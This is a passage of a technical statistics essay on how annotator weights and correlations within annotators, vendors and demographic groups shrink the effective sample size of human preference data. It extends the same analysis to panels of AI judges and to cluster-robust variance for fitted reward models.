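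Someone planning a survey does not yet know the cluster totals, so Lynn and Gabler offer an approximation:

b* ≈ b̄ × (1 + CV² of the cluster sizes) / (1 + CV² of the weights)

The approximation works well for Norway, where it gives 43.3, but it assumes that every cluster contains the same mixture of weights. A multiplier for trusted annotators violates that assumption, because all of a specialist's judgements have weight 4 and all of an ordinary annotator's have weight 1. In the running example, the approximation gives 12.8, while the true value is 20. A developer who has the data and the annotator IDs doesn't need the approximation, because b* can be computed in a few lines of code.

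*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes the average cluster size as a reasonable approximation when cluster sizes are unequal. This works when the sizes are similar, but in some preference datasets they are not. In WebGPT, five of the 56 contractors did about half of the work. Even if those five split their half equally and the other 51 did the same with theirs, b* would be about three times the average cluster size.

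### One prolific annotator

The weights-only formula can mislead badly in extreme cases. Suppose 49 annotators supply 10 judgements each and one supplies 510, again 1,000 in total, with ρ_a = 0.1. The developer can weight every judgement equally, or can give every annotator the same total weight by dividing each judgement's weight by the number of judgements its annotator supplied.

| | Equal judgement weights | Equal annotator weights |
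|---|---|---|
| Prolific annotator's share of total weight | 51% | 2% |
| n_eff from weights alone | 1,000 | 510 |
| b* | 265 | 10.2 |
| Full design effect | 27.4 | 3.76 |
| n_eff with ρ_a = 0.1 | 36 | 266 |

Equal annotator weights make the effective sample size seven times as large as equal judgement weights do, but the weights-only formula gives a reduction of almost half. The formula ranks the two schemes in the wrong order because it ignores who made the judgements. The plain average cluster size is still 20, and using it with equal judgement weights gives an effective sample size of 345, over nine times the true figure.

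A rearrangement of the exact formula explains the reversal. Dividing the variance by σ² gives

1/n_eff = (1 − ρ_a)/n_w + ρ_a/m_a

where n_w is the weights-only effective sample size, (Σw_i)²/Σw_i², and m_a is the effective number of annotators:

m_a = (ΣW_a)² / ΣW_a²

W_a is an annotator's total weight, so m_a is Kish's formula applied to people instead of judgements. The first term on the right is the noise in single judgements, and the second comes from differences between annotators. Only adding annotators or dividing weight more evenly among the existing ones can reduce the second term.

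Although 50 people took part, the effective number of annotators is only 3.8 with equal judgement weights, compared with 50 with equal annotator weights. The gain from this larger effective number is far greater than the loss from unequal judgement weights. Equal judgement weights would be better if the correlation ρ_a were zero, but equal annotator weights are better once ρ_a exceeds only about 0.004.

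The prolific annotator's extra judgements add very little to the effective sample size in this example. If the developer deleted 500 of that annotator's 510 judgements, leaving 50 annotators with 10 each, the effective sample size would be 263. Keeping every judgement and giving annotators equal weight would raise it only to 266.

The two schemes can also estimate different quantities. Equal judgement weights estimate the win rate among the judgements as supplied, so an annotator who supplied half of them determines half of the estimate. The two estimates need not differ much in practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated category averages both ways, and the two versions differed by less than one point in every category. Even when the estimates are similar, their precision can still differ greatly.

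Economists have run into the same problem with large clusters such as states or industries. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, show that the usual methods for calculating standard errors from clustered data become unreliable when some clusters make up too large a share of the data. They report that 77% of the empirical articles published in two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 did not meet the condition these methods require. One of their two remedies is to reweight the data by cluster size.

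A simple count of annotators is therefore a poor guide to whether a dataset has enough of them. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for economists, repeats a suggestion that 42 clusters are enough for reliable standard errors, and adds that 20 may be enough if they are equal in size. It warns that the effective number is lower when sizes vary. Economists calculate that number somewhat differently, but the same caution applies to annotators. The running example has 50 annotators, but the specialists have four times the weight of the others, so the effective number is 32.

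### Annotators inside groups

Judgements by different annotators in the same group, such as a vendor, may also be correlated. Let ρ_g be this correlation. Two judgements by the same annotator still have correlation ρ_a, which is normally larger than ρ_g because it includes whatever that annotator shares with the rest of the group. Judgements from different groups are uncorrelated.

The method of the 1999 proof extends to this case. Let W_g be the total weight of a group. Pairs of judgements by the same annotator contribute ΣW_a² − Σw_i², as before. All pairs within the same group contribute ΣW_g² − Σw_i², and subtracting the pairs by the same annotator leaves ΣW_g² − ΣW_a² for pairs of colleagues. The variance of the weighted sum is

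σ² [Σw_i² + ρ_a(ΣW_a² − Σw_i²) + ρ_g(ΣW_g² − ΣW_a²)]

and so

design effect = [n Σw_i² / (Σw_i)²] × [1 + (b*_a − 1)ρ_a + (b*_g − b*_a)ρ_g]

with b*_a = ΣW_a²/Σw_i² and b*_g = ΣW_g²/Σw_i².

Suppose that five vendors employ ten of the 50 annotators each, and that all ten specialists work for the same vendor. Four vendors then have a total weight of 200, and the specialists' vendor has 800. The sum of the squares is 4 × 200² + 800², or 800,000, and dividing by 4,000 gives b*_g = 200. With ρ_a = 0.1 and ρ_g = 0.02,

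design effect = 1.5625 × [1 + 19 × 0.1 + 180 × 0.02] = 1.5625 × 6.5 = 10.16

The effective sample size is 98, less than half of the 221 that the developer would calculate by accounting only for correlation within annotators. Judgements by two colleagues are only a fifth as strongly correlated as two judgements by the same person, but for each judgement there are 180 by colleagues at the same vendor and only 19 others by the same annotator.

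Survey statisticians already have this result for equal weights and equal clusters. IDinsight's *Three Stage Sampling*, a guide from a development research organisation, derives an equivalent formula for surveys that pick districts, then villages within them, and then households. According to the guide, the largest clusters usually dominate the variance if the correlations at the two levels are similar. Chen and Rust published a more general extension of Kish's formula in 2017 that also covers stratified samples. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter supply software for it in *deffCR*.

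When annotators from several vendors judge the same prompt, prompts do not fit this nested pattern. The analyst still works out the correlation for each kind of pair, including pairs that share only a prompt, and adds up the products of the paired judgements' weights.

### The ceiling from few groups

The formula with groups can also be split into separate sources of error:

1/n_eff = (1 − ρ_a)/n_w + (ρ_a − ρ_g)/m_a + ρ_g/m_g

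where m_g = (ΣW_g)²/ΣW_g² is the effective number of groups. In the example it is 3.2, since one of the five vendors has half of the total weight. The three terms are 0.9/640, 0.08/32 and 0.02/3.2, or 0.0014, 0.0025 and 0.0063. Differences between vendors account for just over 60% of the variance.

Collecting more data from the same places can shrink the other terms but never this one. The next table assumes that the vendors' shares of the weight stay the same:

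| What the developer adds | n_eff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 |
| Ten times as many judgements from the same 50 annotators | 112 |
| Unlimited judgements from the same 50 annotators | 114 |
| Ten times as many annotators at the same five vendors, with 20 judgements each | 151 |
| Unlimited annotators and judgements at the same five vendors | 160 |

The ceiling of 160 is m_g/ρ_g, or 3.2/0.02. A second set of 1,000 judgements from five new vendors, with the same pattern of weights, would double the effective sample size to 197, which is more than any number of judgements from the original five could give.

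With a single group, the ceiling is 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this case to check how correlation would affect its estimates of how much data a comparison of AI models requires. To match n_0 independent judgements, a single cluster must supply

n = n_0(1 − ρ) / (1 − n_0ρ)

which grows without limit as n_0ρ approaches 1. With ρ = 0.02, matching 40 independent judgements takes 196 real ones, matching 49 takes 2,401, and matching 50 is impossible. The paper treats all of its judgements as one cluster in order to be cautious, since many small clusters would do less damage.

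Medical researchers face the same ceiling when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a quick feasibility test for such trials: the number of clusters in each arm must be larger than ρ times the number of people per arm that an ordinary trial would need. Their example is a trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives in each arm, designed to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. An ordinary trial would need 385 women per arm. If ρ is 0.005, the product is about 2, and the trial needs only 22 women per team. If ρ is 0.07, the product is 27, and the trial could not reliably detect a rise of less than 12 points, however many women took part.

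The same test works for equally weighted vendors. To reach an effective sample size of 640 with ρ_g = 0.02, a developer needs more than 640 × 0.02 = 12.8 vendors, so at least 13. With five vendors, the effective sample size can't exceed 250. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which, with ρ = 0.02, five clusters per arm are not enough to give a trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. By the standard formula, that takes about 251 independent people per arm, just above the limit of 250 for five clusters.

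### When group differences count as sampling error

The ceiling exists only if the developer wants to draw conclusions about vendors outside the dataset. The five vendors are then a sample, and the win rate has sampling error because another five would have given a somewhat different result. Statisticians call such groups random. Groups are fixed if the developer wants to draw conclusions only about the groups already in the data. Differences between them are then part of what the developer is measuring, and repeating the study would mean using the same groups.

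In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that when researchers are describing a population, the reason to adjust is that the population contains clusters missing from the sample. Researchers in economics often adjust whenever doing so changes the result, but the data can't show whether the adjustment is appropriate, because that depends on how researchers drew the sample and what they want to know.

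A simulation in the paper supports the argument. An invented population of ten million people belonged to 100 clusters, and a treatment raised the outcome in half of the clusters and lowered it in the other half. A random sample of about 100,000 people included every cluster. The usual adjustment for clusters gave a standard error of 0.100 for the average effect, compared with 0.004 without it. The smaller figure was correct because there were no unseen clusters to allow for.

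For preference data, the choice can change the effective sample size by a factor of seven. Each row of the next table uses the same 1,000 judgements, the same weights and the same correlations:

| Target quantity: the weighted win rate among | Terms that count as sampling error | n_eff |
|---|---|---|
| These 50 annotators | Single judgements | 711 |
| All annotators at these five vendors | Single judgements, annotators | 256 |
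| Annotators at vendors in general | Single judgements, annotators, vendors | 98 |

The effective sample size for a fixed set of 50 annotators is higher than the 640 from the weights-only formula, because differences between those annotators, which account for a tenth of the variance, no longer count as error. Treating the annotators as fixed makes sense if the developer has chosen a panel of experts and wants the model to follow those particular people. More often, annotators represent a larger population, and the developer should treat them as random.

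A company that will always buy its data from the same five vendors may treat them as fixed, but one that reports what "people" prefer should treat them as a sample from a larger population, because a sixth vendor might have given a different answer. If five of only eight suitable vendors took part, the appropriate treatment lies between these two. Abadie and colleagues note that the conventional adjustment implicitly assumes that the sample contains only a small fraction of the clusters in the population.

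Demographic groups are usually fixed. If a developer wants to estimate the share of US adults who prefer the new assistant, and the dataset covers every age group, there is no unseen age group to generalise to. Disagreement between the young and the old is part of the national figure, and the developer needs to weight each age group by its share of US adults. The individual annotators within each age group are still a sample.

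All ten specialists in the running example work for one vendor. If they pick the new assistant more often than the other annotators do, the developer cannot tell from the data whether the reason is their expertise, which it wanted to include, or something particular to that vendor, such as its instructions. That vendor carries half of the total weight. The value of 0.02 for ρ_g has to come from outside the specialists' data, because differences between specialist vendors cannot be estimated from a single vendor.

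## How strongly judgements are correlated in practice

In the running example, ρ_a = 0.1 and ρ_g = 0.02 reduce the effective sample size from 640 to 98, but both values are assumptions. A developer knows the weights exactly but has to estimate the correlations or take them from someone else's data. The closest published evidence is mostly about related quantities, such as agreement about whether an image is harmful, so applying it to choices between two answers takes some care.

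### Correlation across prompts and on the same prompt

ρ_a and ρ_g describe how far one choice helps to predict another on a different prompt, by the same annotator or by a colleague. A separate correlation, φ (phi), describes several judges' errors on the same item. If one judge gets an item wrong, φ measures how far that helps to predict whether another judge gets it wrong too.

Annotators can agree perfectly on every prompt even when ρ_a is zero. If everyone always picks the same answer, and the new assistant wins on a random 60% of prompts, one annotator's choice predicts everyone else's on that prompt but doesn't help predict anyone's choice on the next. ρ_a can also be positive when two annotators' choices on the same prompt are unrelated. If half of the annotators pick the new assistant 75% of the time, the other half pick it 45% of the time, and each of them decides every prompt independently,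 ρ_a is about 0.09.

φ matters when several judges vote on one item. Count a judge's error as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and suppose that every pair of judges has the same correlation φ. Kish's cluster formula then applies, with the item as the cluster and the k judges as its members, and dividing k by the design effect gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As the number of judges k grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. With φ = 0.25, the limit is 4 votes, and four judges are equivalent to 2.3 independent votes while a hundred are equivalent to 3.9.

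A high φ makes the majority label on each item less reliable, but it has no effect on a dataset like PRISM, which has one annotator per prompt. ρ_a and ρ_g affect PRISM and every other dataset in which an annotator or vendor supplies more than one judgement.

### An assumed value for colleagues

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 between workers in the same cluster, much higher than the running example's 0.02. Their 1,000 workers, in clusters of 200 and with one judgement each, would provide only as much information as about 48 or 25 independent judgements, respectively. The first figure is close to 50, the maximum for five clusters at a correlation of 0.1.

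These values are illustrations, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk knew of no direct measurement in September 2026. They argue that the correlation could be substantial because people in the same cluster often give similar answers in surveys about attitudes and sensitive topics, and because annotators at one vendor may share schedules, policies and exposure to distressing material. These are good reasons to expect some correlation, but they don't favour 0.1 over 0.01.

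The correlation is easier to judge when converted into win rates. With an overall win rate of 60%, ρ = 0.1 implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between vendors, the same as it did between annotators. A developer who tallied the choices by vendor would almost certainly notice differences that large. With ρ = 0.02 the standard deviation is 7 points, which seems more believable. It is also harder to spot, because chance produces differences of 3 or 4 points between vendors that supply 200 independent judgements each.

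Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mainly worry that stressful work may change what annotators prefer. In one of their scenarios, a fifth of the judgements shift by 15 percentage points, which moves the average by 3 points. With 1,000 independent judgements, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so an analyst would have a reasonable chance of noticing the shift. With an effective sample size of 48, the standard error could be as high as 7.2 points, and the analyst would not be able to distinguish the shift from noise.

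### Differences between individual annotators

There is better evidence about individuals, because PRISM gives each annotator an ID. Its participants also scored answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on PRISM and then fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 annotators:

annotator's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise

The offset is high for people who give generous scores, and the slope is high for people whose scores rise steeply as answers improve.

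After allowing for the small number of scores from each person, Raj estimates that the offsets have a variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of almost 11 points. The noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. These figures give a rough intraclass correlation for the scores, once the reward model's prediction has been taken out:

115.7 / (115.7 + 23.5²) = 0.17

If the noise figure already includes the differences in offset, as Raj's description suggests, the correlation is 115.7/23.5², or 0.21. With either value, an average of 1,000 scores, 20 from each of 50 equally weighted annotators, would have an effective sample size of between 200 and 240.

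However, neither value is ρ_a for choices. An annotator who adds ten points to every score adds them to both answers, so the offset cancels when the annotator compares the two. An annotator's slope changes the size of the gap between the scores but reverses their order only if it is negative, and only one annotator in 1,394 had a negative slope in the final estimates. Raj's adjustments therefore left the share of correctly predicted choices unchanged at 68.3%. ρ_a for choices depends on differences of taste that can reverse the order of two answers, such as a liking for long answers, and a line fitted to a single reward score cannot represent these differences.

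Raj also tried the method on MultiPref, where annotators compare two answers directly. A formula based on the estimated differences between annotators predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. Raj attributes the failure to MultiPref's five-point scale, which does not fit the method's assumption of normally distributed effects. The small improvement therefore doesn't show that MultiPref's annotators all judge alike.

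In PRISM, the differences between people were fairly stable. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the typical error in predicting scores by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. When Raj fitted the lines to the earliest 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, the reduction was still 7.6%. This suggests that the differences reflect lasting habits more than passing moods, although PRISM's participants did too little work to show how months of annotation might affect them. When Raj instead tested the lines on conversations left out of the fitting, the reduction was 5.9%, so scores from one conversation probably resemble each other more than scores the same person gave in different conversations. An analyst may need to treat each conversation as a cluster within the annotator.

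Demographic traits explained very little. Raj compared the slopes and offsets across six traits: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for the number of tests, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant, and gender accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Since offsets account for about a fifth of the variance in scores, gender would produce a correlation of only about 0.004 (0.018 × 0.2) between two people's scores.

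### Differences between demographic groups

Researchers who study safety ratings have looked at groups more closely. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a way to test whether members of a demographic group share a perspective. They measure how much the members agree with one another and how much they agree with people outside the group. One of their measures is Krippendorff's alpha:

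alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The cross-group version uses only pairs of raters from different groups. The group association index is agreement within the group divided by agreement across groups, so it equals 1 if members agree with outsiders as much as with each other.

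The method needs data in which many people rate the same items. One dataset Prabhakaran and colleagues used has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 104 people. Ordinary significance tests assume independent ratings, but these ratings share raters and items. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times, leaving each person's ratings intact, and check how often a random group looks as cohesive as the real one.

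Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, applied the method to about 1,000 AI-generated images. They recruited 630 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement was low throughout, averaging 0.25. For groups defined by a single trait, the index ranged from 0.97 to 1.12. Black raters had the highest value, and theirs was the only result among these groups that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Some narrower groups were more distinctive, with an index of 1.38 for Black raters from Generation Z and 1.29 for Black millennials. Raj's tests examined one trait at a time, so they could have missed such combinations in PRISM.

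These coefficients measure agreement about the same item, whereas ρ_g measures correlation between group members' judgements of different items. Suppose half of a set of images are violent and half, chosen independently, contain stereotypes. Everyone in one group marks only the violent images as unsafe, and everyone in another marks only the stereotyped ones. Agreement is perfect within each group and no better than chance between them. But both groups mark half of the images, so knowing that one member marked an image doesn't help predict whether another member of the same group will mark a different one, and ρ_g is zero.

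The opposite case is just as easy to construct. If everyone answers at random, but one group marks 70% of images as unsafe and the other 30%, nobody agrees beyond chance and both alphas are zero. Yet if the groups are equal in size, ρ_g is 0.16, because the average rating depends heavily on which group supplied the ratings. Another problem is that the index is a ratio, so it is 1 both for two groups that agree almost perfectly and for two that hardly agree at all.

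The average ratings in the study by Rastogi and colleagues say more about ρ_g. On a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe), women gave an average of 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters gave 1.20 and white raters 0.77. A woman's rating was higher than a man's with probability 0.55, and a Black rater's was higher than a white rater's with probability 0.57. If ratings were normally distributed with the same spread in every group, which is only roughly true of a five-point scale, these probabilities would correspond to gaps of 0.18 and 0.25 standard deviations. For two equally large groups a gap of d gives

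ρ_g = (d/2)² / (1 + (d/2)²)

or about 0.008 for gender and 0.015 for the comparison of Black and white raters, the ethnic groups that differed most.

These values are close to the 0.02 that the running example assumes for vendors, but they describe a different kind of group. A developer can usually treat demographic groups as fixed, but not vendors. Vendors also train their annotators, and training may matter more than demographics. Rastogi and colleagues also had five raters trained in specific safety policies judge each image. For about a quarter of the images, most of these experts answered "safe" but the larger group judged the image unsafe, and the disagreement was greatest for images showing bias. Some of that gap depends on the cutoff the researchers chose for "unsafe", since the experts answered "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" and the other raters used the five-point scale. Even so,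 raters with the same training can miss the same problems, which is a concern for a developer whose specialists all come from one vendor.

### How much the uncertainty matters

None of these studies supplies a value of ρ_a or ρ_g that a developer could simply adopt for choices between two answers. The table shows what a range of values would mean for the running example, with all ten specialists at one of five vendors:

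| Correlation between colleagues (ρ_g) | n_eff if ρ_a = 0.05 | n_eff if ρ_a = 0.1 | n_eff if ρ_a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 221 | 133 |
| 0.005 | 225 | 168 | 112 |
| 0.02 | 115 | 98 | 76 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 54 | 46 |

The effective sample size varies by a factor of seven, although the weights are the same throughout. Every entry is far below the 640 that the weights alone would give, so in this dataset the correlations matter much more than the multiplier for specialists. Unless ρ_g is very small, it matters more than the other correlation. It is also harder to estimate, because a developer with 50 annotators can compare 50 individual win rates but only five vendor win rates.

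### Panels of AI judges

Correlated errors on the same item are easier to study in AI systems than in people, because many models can judge thousands of items at little cost. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The dataset included 100 people's answers for each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common one.

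The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. The ceiling was 1/0.391, or 2.56, and five models already gave 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model, which managed 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

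Hard items could explain some of the correlation, since all the models are more likely to get them wrong. To check, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed. This keeps the effect of difficulty and removes any other link between the models. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way explains only a small part of the correlation.

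Kohli also gave the panel 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, which is closer to preference data because the models choose the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.440, and the panel was worth 1.99 independent votes. The panel was 92.7% accurate, while its best member alone was 95.5% accurate. Better weighting helped little in any of the tests. Weighting each model by its accuracy raised the panel's score on the sentence pairs from 72.0% to 72.2%, and the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset.

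Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) applied Kohli's formula to a larger panel at Amazon in *SynthAVE*. They combined seven models with three prompts to make 21 judges, and asked each judge whether a product's description supported a claim about the product, such as its colour. The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The true correlation may be higher. For 89% of the products, the researchers accepted the original machine-generated label because the panel's majority agreed with it, so mistakes that the majority shared with the label generator did not count as errors.

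Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, studied judges that give scores instead of votes. The scores of 13 models had average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 on three benchmarks. These figures overstate the problem, because even two perfect judges would have a correlation of 1 when some answers are better than others. To correct for this, Acharya and colleagues also recorded whether each model's score was close to the reference score. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation between those records was between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the benchmark and on how close a score had to be. At that level of correlation, three judges are worth about one and a half independent judges. In their experiments, accuracy improved markedly from one judge to three and very little after that, as the formula predicts.

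The panels did different tasks and the researchers defined errors differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Acharya and colleagues | 3 | 0.45–0.53 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.9–2.2 |

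The number of effective votes doesn't determine whether a panel is worth using. Scarinci and colleagues' panel had barely more effective votes than Kohli's, yet it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 92% for its best single judge.

### Judges from the same family

Judges on a panel can use the same model, much as annotators can work for the same vendor. Scarinci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between judges that used different models. By Kish's formula, three judges that use one model with different prompts are worth 1.5 independent votes, while three that use different models are worth 1.8. The panel with three models was also more accurate, at 91.8% compared with 89.9%. Going from seven judges with different models to all 21 judges adds only about a quarter of a vote.

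In Kohli's panel, a "family" was a set of models from one company, and sharing a family made much less difference. The two same-company pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the panel's effective sample size fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

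It would therefore have been badly wrong to assume that judges from different companies were independent. The formula for annotators within groups also treats vendors as independent, but judgements from different vendors may be correlated if the vendors recruit from the same pool of workers or follow the same instructions from the developer.

### What AI panels show about people

Kohli reports 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective votes for people on three datasets, compared with 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 for the nine models. The method doesn't support the conclusion that human annotators are two or three times as independent as AI judges, because Kohli did not follow individual annotators from item to item. Kohli instead drew ten labels at random for each item from the pooled answers of the 100 people, as if annotators were interchangeable. If the formula was then applied with k = 10, the human figures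 correspond to correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16.

The random draws preserve the tendency of errors to concentrate on difficult items, but they lose who gave which answer. They therefore cannot show whether one person's judgements of different items are correlated, or whether colleagues share more mistakes than strangers do. The definition of an error also favours people over models. The right answer is whatever most of the 100 people chose, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct, while all nine models can be marked wrong on the same item.

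The AI results show that judges who seem different can still make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them may achieve little. The results don't provide values for ρ_a or ρ_g, or a value of φ for human annotators, who, unlike language models, haven't all learned from overlapping collections of text. The panels' errors were also measured against a reference answer, while a developer who wants to know which assistant people prefer may have no right answer to compare with.

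The difference between the human and AI figures would matter for a dataset such as MultiPref, which has four human judgements for each pair of answers. Those four would count as 3.2 to 2.7 independent votes at the human correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, but as 1.8 at the 0.39 of Kohli's AI panel. MultiPref identifies its annotators, so an analyst could calculate how often particular annotators depart from the majority together instead of borrowing a correlation from another task.

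## From a weighted average to a fitted reward model

The design effects so far apply to an average, such as the new assistant's win rate. A reward model can have billions of parameters, and developers use it to score answers that no annotator has seen. The results for averages apply directly to the smallest possible reward model, but they need more adjustment as the model grows.

### One score difference

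The smallest reward model has one parameter, Δ, which is the new assistant's score minus the old assistant's. Every judgement compares the two assistants, and y_i is again 1 if the annotator picked the new one. The loss for a judgement changes with Δ at the rate σ(Δ) − y_i, so the weighted loss is lowest when

Σw_i [y_i − σ(Δ)] = 0

This makes σ(Δ) equal to the weighted win rate, ȳ_w, and the fitted score difference is the log-odds of that rate:

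Δ̂ = log[ȳ_w / (1 − ȳ_w)]

For a win rate of 60%, Δ̂ is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A small change in a win rate of p moves the log-odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much, and the variance grows by the square of that factor. Since the variance of the win rate is the design effect times p(1 − p)/n,

Var(Δ̂) ≈ design effect / [n p(1 − p)]

The design effect is therefore the same as for the win rate. In the running example, with a win rate of 60%, it has these consequences:

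| What the developer allows for | n_eff | Standard error of Δ̂ | 95% interval for Δ | Interval as a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither weights nor correlations | 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 57% to 63% |
| Weights | 640 | 0.081 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 56% to 64% |
| Weights, annotators and vendors | 98 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.81 | 50% to 69% |

In the last row, the interval reaches almost exactly to zero, the value at which the two assistants are equally good.

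The score difference Δ is harder to estimate when annotators nearly agree. With an effective sample size of 640, raising the win rate from 60% to 90% lowers the standard error of the win rate from 0.019 to 0.012 but raises the standard error of Δ from 0.081 to 0.132. If every annotator picks the new assistant, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite value minimises it. The same problem occurs with large neural networks.

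### Several features

In a larger model, the score depends on several features of an answer, such as its length or whether it cites a source. Let x_i be the list of feature differences between the first and second answers in judgement i, and β the list of coefficients. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first answer is p_i = σ(β·x_i), and y_i is now 1 if the annotator did prefer it. Kott (2018), in *A design-sensitive approach to fitting regression models with complex survey data*, explains how survey statisticians fit such models with weights. The coefficients solve

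Σw_i (y_i − p_i) x_i = 0

which is the earlier equation with the feature differences included. The cluster-robust variance of the coefficients is

V = H⁻¹ M H⁻¹

H = Σw_i p_i (1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ

M = Σ_c u_c u_cᵀ

where u_c is the sum of w_i (y_i − p_i) x_i over the judgements in cluster c, and x_i x_iᵀ is the matrix of products of every feature difference with every other. Statisticians call this a sandwich estimate, with H⁻¹ as the bread and M as the filling.

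H is the amount of information in the judgements. A judgement adds more information when the two answers differ a lot and when the outcome is uncertain. The effect of uncertainty comes from p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when p is 0.95. The formula uses the inverse of H, so more information means a smaller variance.

M measures the noise. The part of a choice that the model did not predict is y_i − p_i, and multiplying it by w_i x_i gives that judgement's pull on the coefficients. The formula adds up the pulls within each cluster before squaring them. Suppose an ordinary annotator picks the new assistant in 15 of 20 judgements when the one-parameter model predicts 12. The pulls add up to 3, and the square is 9. Squaring each pull before adding would give 15 × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6², or 4.2, which leaves out the annotator's tendency to lean the same way across judgements.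 For a specialist who made the same choices, the weight of 4 multiplies both figures by 16.

This calculation takes the correlation from the data, so it does not need a value for ρ_a or ρ_g. Kott's version requires pulls in different clusters to be uncorrelated, but allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster.

It does need enough clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, warn that with few clusters the standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes by a lot. If the developer in the running example clusters by annotator, the standard errors miss the correlation between colleagues, but clustering by vendor means estimating the noise from only five totals. In simulations reported in the guide, clustering at too fine a level led to many false positives, and the problem got worse as the sample grew while the number of clusters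 stayed the same. One rule of thumb in the guide is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. This is cautious, but five vendors are still too few for a reliable estimate.

*RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that rates 21 AI judges, uses a Bradley–Terry model partly because cluster-robust error bars are easy to calculate for it. Work on reward models often still assumes independence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for the difference between two answers' scores. Its model lets annotators differ in how consistently they choose the better answer, but it uses one reward function for all of them, and the theory treats their judgements as independent samples. If 50 equally weighted annotators supply 20 judgements each and ρ_a is 0.1, intervals that assume independence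 are too narrow by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7.

### Each prediction has its own design effect

With several features, a dataset no longer has a single design effect. Suppose the model in the running example has two features: which assistant wrote the answer, and whether it is long or short. The new assistant's answer is the longer one in ten of each annotator's 20 judgements and the shorter one in the other ten. Length makes no difference on average, and annotators differ only in how much they like the new assistant, with ρ_a = 0.1 and no correlation between colleagues.

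An annotator who likes the new assistant pulls its coefficient up in all 20 judgements. The same annotator pulls the coefficient for length up in ten judgements and down in the other ten, so the effects cancel. The clustering factor is still 2.9 for the assistant, but only 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for length. Multiplying by the weighting factor of 1.5625 gives the design effects for each coefficient. A predicted score difference that involves both features has a design effect halfway between them, because here the two estimates are uncorrelated and would be equally precise in a simple random sample:

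| Predicted score difference | Design effect | n_eff |
|---|---|---|
| New assistant against old, equal length | 4.53 | 221 |
| Long answer against short, same assistant | 1.41 | 711 |
| Long answer from the new assistant against short answer from the old | 2.97 | 337 |

The weights alone would give 640 in every row. For any other pair of answers, the variance of the predicted score difference is aᵀVa, where a is the list of feature differences between the two answers.

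Even the weighting factor can vary. If the 200 specialist judgements all compared answers of equal length, they would add nothing to the estimate for length. That estimate would rest on the 800 ordinary judgements, which all have the same weight, so the specialist multiplier would not affect its precision.

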